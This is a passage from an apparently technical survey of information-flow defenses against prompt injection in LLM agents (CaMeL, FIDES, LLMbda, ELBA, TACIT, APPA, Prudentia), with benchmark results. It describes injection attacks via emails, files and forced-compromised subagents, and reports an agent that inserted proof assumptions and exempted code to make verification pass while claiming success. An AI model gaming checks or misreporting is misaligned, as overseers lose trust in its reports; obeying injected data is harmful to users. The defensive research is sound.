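Writing the program first has other drawbacks. The privileged model has to write code that processes a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs a description of the output's format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports adding such descriptions to every tool in its tests and calls this a modest, one-time job. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, estimate from GPT-4's response times that the second model could take more than ten seconds to read ten emails. They also note that CaMeL treats whatever the user types as trusted, so an attacker could get a harmful request through by persuading the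 user to paste it in.

### FIDES: hiding results in variables

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. It labels the conversation and every field of every tool result. When a result arrives, it applies this rule to each field:

```
if the field's label is no stricter than the conversation's label:
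    show the field to the planning model
otherwise:
    store the field in a new variable and show only the variable's name
```

In FIDES, the planning model may see the date of an email but only a variable name in place of its text. This keeps the conversation trusted, so the model can still request actions such as sending a message. If the model passes a variable to a tool, FIDES fills in the stored value just before the call and keeps that value's label. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient for a message but allow untrusted text in its body.

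Copying three emails into a chat message needs no more than this. To summarize them first, the planning model calls a quarantined model, which reads the variable and stores its summary in another one. The hard requests are those where the next action depends on what the emails contain, for example:

> Read my latest three emails. If one asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar.

FIDES handles this with a constrained query, which limits the form of the quarantined model's answer:

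1. The agent fetches the emails and hides their text in a variable.
2. The quarantined model answers whether there is a meeting request. FIDES forces the answer to be true or false.
3. The planning model looks at the answer.
4. If the answer is true, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planning model passes that variable to the calendar tool without seeing the details.

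Reading the answer in step 3 exposes the planning model to untrusted data, so a strict policy would forbid step 5. FIDES can make an exception for values as small as a single bit, because a true-or-false answer is unlikely to carry an injected instruction.

### What FIDES stops, and at what price

The standard test for these systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacks. Testers pair each user task with the attacks from the same setting and plant the attacker's instructions in data the agent will read. AgentDojo's code then checks whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's.

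In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. AgentDojo's code had counted three with the checks on, but it can count an attack as successful when the agent requests a forbidden call, even if the policy blocks it.

For this test, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would come from. The test therefore shows that the enforcement works when the labels are right, but not that someone could label a company's data correctly before an attack.

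Policy checks alone also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent. The advantage of FIDES is that the agent can do more of its legitimate work under those checks. The table shows the percentage of user tasks completed without an attack, and the last column is the unweighted average of the four settings.

| Agent | Model | Policy checks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
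| Ordinary | GPT-4o | off | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 | 84 |
| Ordinary | GPT-4o | on | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 | 42 |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | on | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 | 50 |
| Ordinary | o1 | off | 70 | 82 | 96 | 88 | 84 |
| Ordinary | o1 | on | 48 | 75 | 38 | 17 | 44 |
| FIDES | o1 | on | 65 | 68 | 56 | 54 | 61 |

Costa and colleagues describe the loss compared with an unprotected agent as modest. On these averages, it is 34 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The smaller loss with o1 suggests that part of the loss comes from models using the variables badly, and that better models will reduce it. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes confused variable names or fetched untrusted data it did not need.

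Other losses come from the tasks themselves. More than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks require the agent to choose its actions after looking at data, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which a policy against prompt injection has to prevent.

Hiding data can also lead to worse decisions. In one task, the agent was told to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It could see amounts and dates, but the descriptions were hidden in variables. Without looking at them, it guessed that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. This broke no policy because the agent had used only trusted data.

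### LLMbda: a proof that covers the agent's own code

CaMeL has no proof that its interpreter tracks labels correctly. Besides the leak through an untaken branch described earlier, Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could make the interpreter treat the value as trusted.

LLMbda is a small programming language for agents that labels every value, as well as the conversation with the model. One command makes a temporary copy of the conversation, and another empties it. A programmer can therefore create a quarantined model by copying the conversation, emptying the copy, asking the question there and discarding the copy. The answer keeps its untrusted label, and the main conversation stays trusted. If a model replies with code, the code runs under the label of the conversation that produced it, so code from an untrusted conversation cannot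 produce trusted results.

LLMbda prevents the branch leak with a rule like no-sensitive-upgrade. While a program is running a branch that depends on a secret, it may not add a message to a public conversation.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the definition of noninterference has to compare probabilities. Take two runs whose public inputs are the same and whose secret inputs differ. Let P₁(o) and P₂(o) be the probabilities that each run finishes and shows a public observer the output *o*. The theorem guarantees that there is a single Q, the same for both runs, for which

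P₁(o) ≤ Q(o) and P₂(o) ≤ Q(o) for every o, and the sum of all Q(o) is at most 1

If both runs always finish, this forces P₁ and P₂ to be equal, so the observer learns nothing. The definition is looser for runs that may hang or be stopped by a label check. Suppose a program logs "ok" or "retry" with equal probability under one key, and under another key logs "ok" half the time and hangs otherwise. The theorem permits this leak because the first set of probabilities can serve as Q. But if the first key makes "ok" 90% likely and the second makes "retry" 90% likely, the theorem rules the program out, because Q would have to add up to at least 1.8 and probabilities can't total more than 1.

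Garby and colleagues prove that Q exists by imagining a version of the program that skips any computation as soon as its label becomes too secret for the observer, and puts an empty value in its place. Q is the probability distribution of this version's outputs. The version gives the same results whatever the secrets are, and it finishes at least as often as the original.

The same theorem covers integrity, with untrusted inputs in place of secret ones. Garby and colleagues wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The proof covers the interpreter that runs the agents, which is also written in Lean, so there is no separate implementation that might differ from the model. The proof doesn't cover the code that contacts the language model over the network. It also doesn't cover real tools, because LLMbda assumes that all data sources are part of the program. In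 a real deployment, somebody would still have to check the connections to the mail server and the bank.

In 2026, Garby and colleagues tested an LLMbda agent, Randori, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. As in CaMeL, a privileged model writes a program before the agent reads any untrusted data. Such programs often fail at first, and an error message could carry untrusted data back to the privileged model. CaMeL tries to censor these messages, but its retry loop is outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Randori instead retries on made-up data until the program works, then runs it on the real account.

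The privileged model may also write endorsements into the program, before an attack could have influenced the model. An endorsement can, for example, allow the program to take a payment amount from a file.

The table shows the results, together with Garby and colleagues' own tests of CaMeL. Each agent attempted the 16 banking tasks three times without an attack, for 48 runs per agent. Some of the attacked CaMeL runs did not finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

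| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacked runs in which the attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 432 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 432 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsements | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 of 48 | 432 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsements | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 432 of 432 |
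| CaMeL, policy checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |

With endorsements allowed, Randori resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. But about two-thirds of the pairs of task and attack were easy to resist, because the attack needed a tool that a program for the user's task would not need, such as a money transfer when the user wanted a list of recent payments. Writing the program first is usually enough to defeat such an attack, and labels add little protection.

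Separating instructions from data is not always enough. In one task, the agent was told to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program that looped over the instructions in the file and had a branch for each tool. The file's contents could then determine the agent's actions, although the privileged model never read them. With its policy checks off, CaMeL carried out the attacker's instructions in the file.

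### What CaMeL's policy checks cost

CaMeL has a reputation for providing security with a tolerable loss of usefulness. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports that it solves 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, and Tallam and Miller report 67% under a strict policy. In Garby and colleagues' tests, turning on the checks cut the share of banking tasks completed from 67% to 38% with GPT-5.2 and from 71% to 38% with MiMo-v2.5.

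Part of the difference may come from the choice of tasks. The higher figures are for AgentDojo as a whole, and banking is a hard case for flow control. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the ordinary agent also fell to 38% in banking with both GPT-4o and o1 once the policy checks were on. The estimates are also rough because there were only 16 tasks, and Garby and colleagues put the uncertainty on the 38% figure at about 27 percentage points either way.

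But the choice of tasks cannot fully explain the differences between these results. Garby and colleagues also cite another team's test, in which CaMeL completed 7 of the 21 Slack tasks with policies on. If it completes those 7 and 6 of the 16 banking tasks, it would need to complete 52 of the remaining 60 tasks to reach 67% overall, which is possible but unlikely. It could not reach 77% even by completing all 60. The 77% must therefore come from a different setup, perhaps another model, looser policies or no policy checks.

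Randori's better result under enforcement isn't directly comparable with CaMeL's either, because Randori uses only some of CaMeL's policies and its programs can endorse untrusted data. Without endorsements, Randori completed five or six fewer of the 48 runs, but still more than CaMeL did with checks on. The remaining gap may come from the policies that Randori leaves out.

On this benchmark, the checks prevented very few attacks relative to their drawbacks. With the checks off, five attacks on CaMeL succeeded in 622 completed runs. That is weak evidence for leaving them off in practice, because an attacker who knows how CaMeL works could target the values that its program copies from untrusted data instead of trying to give it new instructions.

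### When untrusted data supplies the wrong value

In both successful attacks on Randori, the user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent had endorsed the file, so it made the attacker's payment. Without endorsements, Randori blocks this attack, but it also can't pay the genuine bill.

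Kim and colleagues treat malicious data injection as a separate category of attack because the data need not contain any instruction. A false account number or the name of a malicious software package is enough. Detecting the attack requires knowing the correct value, which a label does not contain.

A stricter policy can require that a call's arguments be trusted, as well as the decision to make the call. The policies in the FIDES tests mostly did not. For money transfers, they required only that the decision be trusted, so an untrusted variable could supply the amount or the recipient. Costa and colleagues give a milder example, in which a hostile email makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. The agent would send that summary to the right person without violating any policy.

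A false value can also affect the person using the agent. Tallam and Miller describe a document with a hidden instruction to send the file to an outside address. CaMeL can stop the agent from sending the file, but if the instruction appears in the agent's summary, the user may follow it and send the file.

Garby and colleagues show that a program with no endorsements can do only what the tools' label checks allow, even if a hostile model wrote it. A reviewer can therefore read the tools' labels and checks instead of such a program, but only to verify claims about where data may go and what may influence it.

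In the clerk's case, the checks would stop Ben's invoice from going to Ada. But if Ada wanted invoice 1203 and someone had altered her email to ask for 1206, another of her own invoices, every check would pass and she would get the wrong one. A rule against choosing invoices from untrusted emails would prevent that, but it would also block Ada's genuine request. The clerk could still read the email herself and type the invoice number into her own request to the agent, where it would count as trusted.

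## Requiring a model to write code that a checker accepts

CaMeL's model writes its program before the agent reads any email, so the program cannot adapt to what an email contains. Another approach lets the model write new code at any time, even after reading the email, but runs the code only if a compiler confirms that every operation in it is permitted. The static checkers described earlier could not examine code generated at run time, but here the compiler checks each new piece of code.

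### The developer fixes the type and the model writes the program

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, built a system of this kind called ELBA. It uses Haskell, where the type of a program shows what effects the program can have. A program of type `Int` computes a whole number and does nothing else. A program that reads files or contacts other machines has a type containing `IO`. Suppose a public website offers an AI calculator that asks a model for a program of type `Int`, and a visitor tells the calculator to delete the server's files before computing a factorial. If the model writes a program that deletes files, the type checker rejects it before it runs, because its type is not `Int`.

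ELBA works as follows:

1. The developer writes a library of permitted operations and specifies the type of program wanted.
2. ELBA sends the model the user's request, the list of operations and the type.
3. The model writes a Haskell program.
4. The compiler checks the program against the type. If the check fails, ELBA returns the error message to the model, which tries again.
5. ELBA runs the program that passed.

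The compiler checks the whole program before any of it runs, so a rejected program has changed nothing. The compiler's error messages can't contain data that the program would have read, so they avoid the problem CaMeL has with run-time errors.

Zhou and colleagues' main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies. Every entry it writes has to come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. In simplified form, the developer's library has three operations:

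```
dblpSearch      :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

The first takes a search phrase and returns a list of DOIs, which are identifiers of papers. The second fetches the record for one DOI, and the third adds a record to the file. `BibIO` is the type of programs that act only through these operations, and the developer asks the model for a program of type `BibIO ()`. If the user wants the earliest paper on a topic, the model might write:

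```
do dois    <- dblpSearch "differential privacy"
   records <- mapM dblpFetchBib dois        -- fetch every record
   appendToBibFile (earliest records)
```

The model writes the function `earliest` itself, and it can do any computation it likes there. But only the library can create a value of type `Trusted Bib`, so the compiler rejects both of these attempts to add an invented paper:

```
appendToBibFile "Smith, A. (2024). A paper that does not exist."
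writeFile "refs.bib" "Smith, A. (2024). A paper that does not exist."
```

The first passes ordinary text where the operation needs a trusted record. The second uses Haskell's standard function for writing files, whose type contains `IO` instead of `BibIO`.

In a test with 100 topics, Zhou and colleagues found no citation with a wrong author, year or DOI among the 925 that ELBA wrote. An ordinary agent with a web search tool got 19 of 1,002 wrong. Some of that difference probably comes from ELBA's access to DBLP, since the other agent wrote its citations from search results and memory. The type also doesn't ensure that a paper is relevant, so an agent that filled the bibliography with real papers on the wrong topic would pass the check.

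A program may call the model again, for example to judge whether the search results look useful. The compiler infers the type needed at that point, and the model called there, or subagent, must write code of that type. A program can therefore restrict its subagents further, but cannot give them powers the program itself lacks.

Zhou and colleagues prove that if Haskell's type system guarantees some property for every program of a given type, the property still holds when programs can call models. The proof replaces each model call with an ordinary Haskell function that asks the model for a program, checks it and runs it. This produces an ordinary program with the same visible effects, so the original guarantee covers it. A limit on how deeply calls can nest ensures that the replacement terminates. The theorem describes a program by its sequence of tool calls with visible effects, so it doesn't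 cover timing. It also doesn't establish that the developer's library is correct. If `dblpFetchBib` accepted records from any website, every program would still pass the check.

### What happens when the subagents obey the attacker

`BibIO` controls where the entries in a file come from, but it attaches no labels to other data. For general flow policies, ELBA requires programs to act through LIO, the Haskell library that keeps one current label for a whole computation. Because LIO checks labels at run time, a program can pass the compiler and still stop halfway, for instance if it reads a page from an untrusted website and then tries to write to the user.

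Zhou and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo's Slack suite, which pairs each of 21 user tasks with each of 5 attacks, for 105 pairs. Their policy lowers a model's privileges to those of the least trusted source it has read. A subagent that reads a stranger's message can no longer do anything the stranger could not do, but unlike Willison's quarantined model, it keeps its other tools.

All four models resisted all 105 attacks even without a policy, so the ordinary test could not show whether the policy added any protection. Zhou and colleagues therefore forced the subagents to obey. Whenever the data given to a subagent contained the marker that AgentDojo puts at the start of an injected instruction, they deleted the subagent's real task and left only the data. They ran all 105 pairs seven times with each model, which gives 735 runs:

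| Model | Attacks resisted, no policy | Attacks resisted, policy on | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, policy on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

With the policy on, AgentDojo's code counted 29 runs as successful attacks because the agent had opened a particular web address. Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 and found that no data had leaked. Their policy allows such a visit as long as the agent has read nothing sensitive and the address carries no data.

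Because the test forces the subagents to be compromised, its result doesn't depend on the model's good judgement. With the policy on, enforcement stopped the attacks, and a more persuasive injection would not have changed that. But the 735 runs repeat the same five attacks, and Zhou and colleagues wrote their policy for a benchmark whose attacks were already public. The subagents also tried to carry out the attacker's task in ordinary ways, and none was told to look for a compiler bug or to signal a secret through timing. The test also doesn't cover false data that contains no instruction, such as a wrong account number.

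The policy reduced completed tasks by 33% to 44%. In runs without an attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks with the policy on and 14 to 18 with it off. CaMeL completed 4 to 6 with its policies on, but the two systems enforce different policies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL because it calls the model again whenever the next step depends on data.

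### Tracking capabilities in Scala

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for Scala, called TACIT. In TACIT, a capability is a value that a program must hold to do something, such as the file object it needs to write to a file. An experimental feature of Scala 3 records in each function's type which capabilities the function can use. A function with no capabilities is pure, which means it can compute a result but can't write, send or change anything outside itself.

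TACIT puts secret data in a wrapper called `Classified`. To work on the data, a program passes a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which accepts only pure functions and wraps the result:

```
secret.map(text => text.length)         // accepted, the length stays wrapped
secret.map(text => file.write(text))    // rejected, the function uses `file`
```

This also stops the "retry" loop, and it doesn't need a program-counter label to do so. Only a function inside `map` can branch on the secret, and that function can't write to the log. A crash inside the function could still reveal something about the secret, so TACIT turns crashes into ordinary failure values, which a program can keep wrapped. TACIT doesn't prevent leaks through timing.

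The model that writes the code usually runs on another company's servers, so it must not receive the secrets either. If the program prints a wrapped value, the user sees the content, but the model receives only `Classified(****)`. To summarize a secret document, the program can pass it to a second model that the user trusts, and the summary comes back wrapped.

Odersky and colleagues tested two models on a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections and added 11 requests in which the user asked for the secrets outright or under a pretext. With the secrets in wrappers, neither model leaked anything in its 131 trials. Without wrappers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Wrapping did not make the agents less useful. Sonnet completed 99% of the ordinary tasks with wrappers. Without them it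 completed 83%, partly because it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo and say it completed a share of tasks comparable to CaMeL's. That overstates the result for o4-mini-high, one of the two models they used, which completed 53% of the office tasks with TACIT and 81% with CaMeL. One attack succeeded under AgentDojo's scoring. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted a planted review that recommended another.

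Like any two-level scheme, `Classified` alone doesn't distinguish one kind of secret from another. Some systems type-check generated code but don't control information flow at all. In *L3M* (2026), types limit which files and processes a generated program can affect, but the working system doesn't yet include the paper's design for information flow.

### How often the code passes

A checker is useful only if models can write code that it accepts. In Zhou and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, ELBA needed an average of 0.13 retries per run and gave up in 7 of 2,688 runs. With TACIT, between 0.3% and 7.9% of programs needed a retry on τ²-bench, a test of customer service agents, depending on the model and the task. Three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher on τ²-bench when writing Scala than when calling tools in the usual way. On a test of fixing software bugs, the one model tested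 scored 41.7% writing Scala and 43.3% calling tools in the usual way.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later project by much the same group, had more trouble. It lets generated Scala code control the agent, including when the agent calls the model again. The compiler rejected 8.6% of the code that DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote for web research and 22.4% of its code for τ²-bench's retail tasks. It rejected 89% of what a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote for the telecom tasks. LACUNA with DeepSeek completed 76% of τ²-bench's tasks, compared with 90% for ordinary tool calling in the paper's own table, though the paper calls the two "on par". Since TACIT had no such drop on the same benchmark, the loss may come from making the model write the agent's control flow rather than from the type check.

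Studies of ordinary programming exercises are less direct evidence, because the programs carry no flow labels. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested GPT-5 and found that 24% of its Haskell programs failed to compile, compared with 5% of its Java programs. GPT-5 solved 42% of the exercises in Haskell and 61% in Java. However, *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) covers five less common languages, including Haskell, and finds that in several cases models do about as well in them as in Python and Java. ELBA's low retry rate suggests that short programs built from a few listed operations are easier to get right than general exercises.

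Weak programming skills make an agent less useful but not less safe, because code that the checker rejects never runs. But passing the check isn't evidence that the code is correct. In AgentDojo, 8 of 1,898 attacks on LACUNA succeeded, and Zhao and colleagues point out that the type check can't stop an attacker from persuading a model to misuse an operation that its task requires.

### Keeping the model away from the checker's settings

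A model that cannot get its code past a checker may try to weaken the check. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a restricted form of the language Ada. SPARK's checking tool, GNATprove, includes a flow analysis. As *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025) explains, a programmer can add a "Depends" contract that lists what each result of a procedure may depend on, and the tool checks the code against it. A contract for the invoice service's log might look like this:

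```
procedure Report (Sent : in Natural; Log : in out Text)
  with Depends => (Log => (Log, Sent));
```

The procedure's specification states that the log's new contents depend only on its old contents and the number sent. If the procedure also used a customer's debt, even just to choose a branch, the analysis would report an error.

The agents completed every module that Philipp assigned, including encryption code and a messaging client, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 required conditions. In an early version, the agent could not prove some conditions, so it inserted statements telling the tool to assume they were true, and then reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, the agent marked parts of the code as exempt from proof. He couldn't ban that too, because code that handles network connections needs the exemption.

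The agents also wrote most of the specifications, and a human reviewed them. One agent swapped two fields in the calculation of an encryption key. Every proof still succeeded because no specification covered the order of the fields. The mistake was discovered only when the program could not exchange encrypted messages with existing software.

If the same model writes the code and its flow contracts, a reviewer has to read every contract. ELBA and TACIT avoid most of that work because the developer, not the model, writes the library's types. In *MAGS* (2026), models write programs, proofs that the programs are safe, and many of the safety rules. The system tests the rules on three safe and three unsafe programs and has people audit a random 20% of the rules. It freezes the rules before any model starts on a proof, so a model cannot loosen a rule to make its own proof easier. An error in an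 unaudited rule could still remain if the six test programs do not expose it.

### What the reviewer of the invoice service reads

The company could have its invoice service rewritten in Haskell on top of a small library:

```
invoices :: Billing [Secret Invoice]
apply    :: (a -> b) -> Secret a -> Secret b
charge   :: Secret Charge -> Billing ()
logLine  :: String -> Billing ()
```

`Secret` is a wrapper like TACIT's `Classified`, and `apply` works like `map`. Like the gateway proposed earlier, the library adds the payment key itself and accepts only a `Charge`, which consists of an amount and an invoice number. It also skips charges of zero, so the model's code doesn't need to check who owes money. The company asks the model for a program of type `Billing ()`.

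Suppose the program tries to write "retry" to the log if Ada owes money. The amount she owes is inside a wrapper, so comparing it with zero gives a wrapped answer. Haskell's `if` needs a plain true or false, so the compiler rejects the program. Writing the amount itself to the log fails too, because `logLine` accepts only plain text.

The program can still log "412 invoices", because `invoices` returns an ordinary list of wrapped items, which the program can count without unwrapping them. The company wants that number in the log. But the number depends on the customer records, so the first line of the interface is a release point, though not an obvious one.

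| What the reviewer reads | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|
| The four operations and their types | Nothing secret leaves a wrapper except the number of invoices. |
| The library code behind them | No other code can open a wrapper, the key goes only to the provider, and a crash inside `apply` does not show in the log. |
| The type requested from the model | It is `Billing ()`, not `IO ()`. |
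| The compiler settings and permitted imports | Safe Haskell, a restricted form of the language without unsafe shortcuts, is switched on, and no permitted module offers a way round the library. |
| The build and deployment scripts | The server runs only the program that passed the check, and the model cannot edit anything in this table. |

To check the claim about the log, the reviewer does not need to read the rest of the code, which includes the 20,000 lines of the service, any code that subagents write while it runs, and the model's failed attempts. If an adversary replaced any of that code, the compiler would check the replacement against the same type. As with the earlier static checkers, the claim does not cover leaks through timing or termination, or wrong amounts.

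The library might be much shorter than the service. TACIT's reusable part has about 1,000 lines, and its interfaces for τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks have a few hundred lines each. The company also has to trust the compiler, which is far larger and which nobody at the company will read. Many other people depend on a mature compiler and report its bugs, but TACIT relies on a Scala feature that is still experimental.

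The model can rewrite the service every day without creating new work for the reviewer, as long as the four operations stay the same. But no program of type `Billing ()` can log the names of customers whose payments failed. If the company wants that, somebody has to add an operation that takes a customer's name out of its wrapper, and the reviewer has to decide whether every program of that type should be able to use it.

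## Keeping labels from spreading until nothing is allowed

Label creep is the spread of restrictive labels until they block legitimate actions. It was mild when LIO blocked the "customer done" log message, because the programmer could fix it by moving one line. The invoice service can work through four fixed operations because its job stays the same, but an agent gets a new job with every request, and what it reads for one can restrict what it may do in the next. If the agent works all day in one conversation, the labels can block every sink it needs.

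### Five reads

Suppose Ada's payment has failed. A clerk asks an agent to find out why, reply to Ada, and add a note to the billing team's ticket. The conversation has one label, the set of people who may read everything in it. Each time the agent reads a source, the system removes from that set anyone who may not read the source.

| Source | Who may read the source | Who may read the conversation afterwards | Sink that closes |
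|---|---|---|---|
| Price list | billing, sales, operations, auditor, Ada | billing, sales, operations, auditor, Ada | none |
| Ada's account record | billing, sales, auditor, Ada | billing, sales, auditor, Ada | operations ticket |
| Ada's payment history | billing, auditor, Ada | billing, auditor, Ada | sales channel |
| Internal note about a disputed charge | billing, auditor | billing, auditor | email to Ada |
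| Incident report | operations, auditor | auditor | billing ticket |

The fourth read stops the agent from replying to Ada, even to say "We are looking into it." After the fifth, the only sink it can still write to is the auditor, who has no part in this job.

Reading more data never loosens an agent's label. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove this in *APPA* for labels that combine a set of readers with a level of trust. Combining labels intersects their sets of readers, so a reader who has been removed cannot return. They also prove that with |U| possible readers and |T| levels of trust, a label can become stricter at most |U| + |T| − 1 times. With five readers and two levels, the limit is six, which a busy agent could reach within minutes.

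Language models make label creep worse. In an ordinary program, a checker could determine that the reply to Ada uses only two of the five sources. A model's reply gets the join of all five labels, even if the incident report had no effect on the reply. How to separate the sources after they have passed through a model is an open research problem, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

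Most remedies keep the conservative rule that an output carries the labels of everything that might have influenced it. They change what the model reads, when it reads it, or who can make an exception. Remedies that estimate influence drop the rule.

### Reading in a disposable branch

LIO can run the code that handles a secret in a separate block, and FIDES can send a question to a quarantined model. APPA, Kravchenko and colleagues' system, gives an ordinary agent a similar option. The agent can start a child, a copy of the conversation with its own label. The child reads the restricted source and returns an answer, and APPA discards the rest of the child's conversation.

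In Ada's case, a child could read the incident report and tell the parent whether the company caused the failure. The parent fixes the form of the answer before the child reads anything. The answer may be true or false, a number within set limits, or a choice from a fixed list, but it can't be free text. The child starts with the parent's label because it also starts with the parent's text. If it started with a clean label, it could publish everything the parent had read.

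Even when its form is restricted, an answer of "true" tells Ada something about a report she may not read, and a hostile source could make the child answer falsely. The agent can use the answer in its reply only if somebody has decided in advance that such answers may carry a less restrictive label. That decision belongs to the TCB. Without it, the answer brings the report's label back into the main conversation. Discarding a child also doesn't undo its actions, such as sending an email.

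Kravchenko and colleagues measured the effect on Bench-Corp, 20 office tasks they designed to test features like these. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88% of 200 runs, compared with 56.5% without branches. A third version kept the branches but didn't tell the agent which steps, such as getting an approval, would make a blocked call acceptable. It completed 35%. No attack succeeded against any version. The results show that branches help with tasks that need them, but they don't measure how common such tasks are.

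On AgentThreatBench, a benchmark from another group, APPA completed 64% to 77% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt, and an unprotected agent completed 83% to 98%. On three tasks, APPA's correct answers lacked an exact phrase that the scoring program required, which accounts for about 12 percentage points of its failures. When the prompt encouraged agents to follow instructions hidden in data, attacks succeeded in 40% to 67% of the unprotected agent's runs and in none of APPA's.

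### Reading late

The agent in the example could have done both parts of its job by changing the order of its steps. It could read the first three sources, reply to Ada, read the internal note, update the billing ticket, and then open the incident report. This order needs no exception and loses no security. It works only if the reply doesn't depend on the last two sources, and if the agent knows before reading a source which later actions that will block.

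*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, an agent that plans this way. It runs on top of FIDES, which hides untrusted data in variables. FIDES doesn't give the planning model the policy, so the model may unexpectedly lose permission to act after opening a variable. Prudentia gives the model the conversation's current label and the rule for each tool. Before opening a variable, the model is supposed to explain why it has to and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards.

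In one test, the user asked for a summary of a day's appointments and for a password-reset link from an email. The planning model classified the task as only showing text to the user, with no risky action to follow. It then opened the untrusted appointment descriptions and the email without asking for approval, and finished the task.

After Prudentia opens one variable without a person's endorsement, it opens all the others, because the conversation is already untrusted. This is reasonable for a two-level integrity label, which can't get any worse once it is untrusted. But if a label lists permitted readers, each additional source could shorten the list and block another sink.

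Some tools read and send in a single call, so the agent can't choose the order. Bench-Corp has a tool that reads a confidential finance record and emails it to an outside lawyer. A monitor that checks only the label before the call would allow the call, because the agent has not read the record yet. APPA computes the label the conversation would have after the read and blocks the call before it runs. It also blocks any read that would make the label stricter until the agent either accepts the stricter label or moves the read into a branch.

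### Asking a person to endorse or approve

Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, and each item requires an action that only a trusted conversation may take. If the agent reads the email without having it endorsed, a person has to approve ten actions. Prudentia can instead ask the person to endorse the email, which makes it count as trusted, so the agent can carry out all ten items after one interruption. The model can skip the request when no risky action will follow.

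Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests exaggerated the drawbacks of flow control. In those tests, protected agents could not ask a person for help. They were compared with unprotected agents, which in real products ask for approval before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the approvals each agent would need on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. With GPT-5, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 52 approvals. An agent that used labels and asked only when a call broke the policy needed 40, with no change in the tasks completed.

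The next table compares FIDES with Prudentia. The figures are averages over five runs, and the approvals are totals for all the tasks the agent completed.

| Model | Approvals, FIDES | Approvals, Prudentia | Completed without help, FIDES | Completed without help, Prudentia | Completed in all, FIDES | Completed in all, Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3% | 42.5% | 56.3% | 61.4% |
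| o3-mini | 18.8 | 16.4 | 50.1% | 59.1% | 64.3% | 69.8% |
| o4-mini | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2% | 59.4% | 75.7% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 80.0% |

With GPT-5, Prudentia needed less than a fifth as many approvals as FIDES and completed about as many tasks, but with GPT-4o, it needed three times as many approvals and completed fewer tasks without help. Planning around labels seems to require a model that reasons well. It also takes more computation. On the banking tasks, o4-mini processed about six times as much input with Prudentia as with FIDES, although most of it was repeated text that providers charge less for.

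Kolluri and colleagues ran these tests without human participants. They counted policy violations in the agents' logs and assumed a person would have approved each one. They excluded failed tasks because in most of them the agent repeated forbidden calls so many times that a real user would have stopped it.

Asking fewer questions helps because people who see many prompts start approving them without reading. But endorsing an email is a bigger decision than approving one action. A clerk who skims the email and misses a hidden eleventh item has authorized that item too, while a separate prompt would have shown her the action itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists people among the weak points of any security design for reasons like this. An attacker can't stop Prudentia from asking, but can still try to influence the person's answer.

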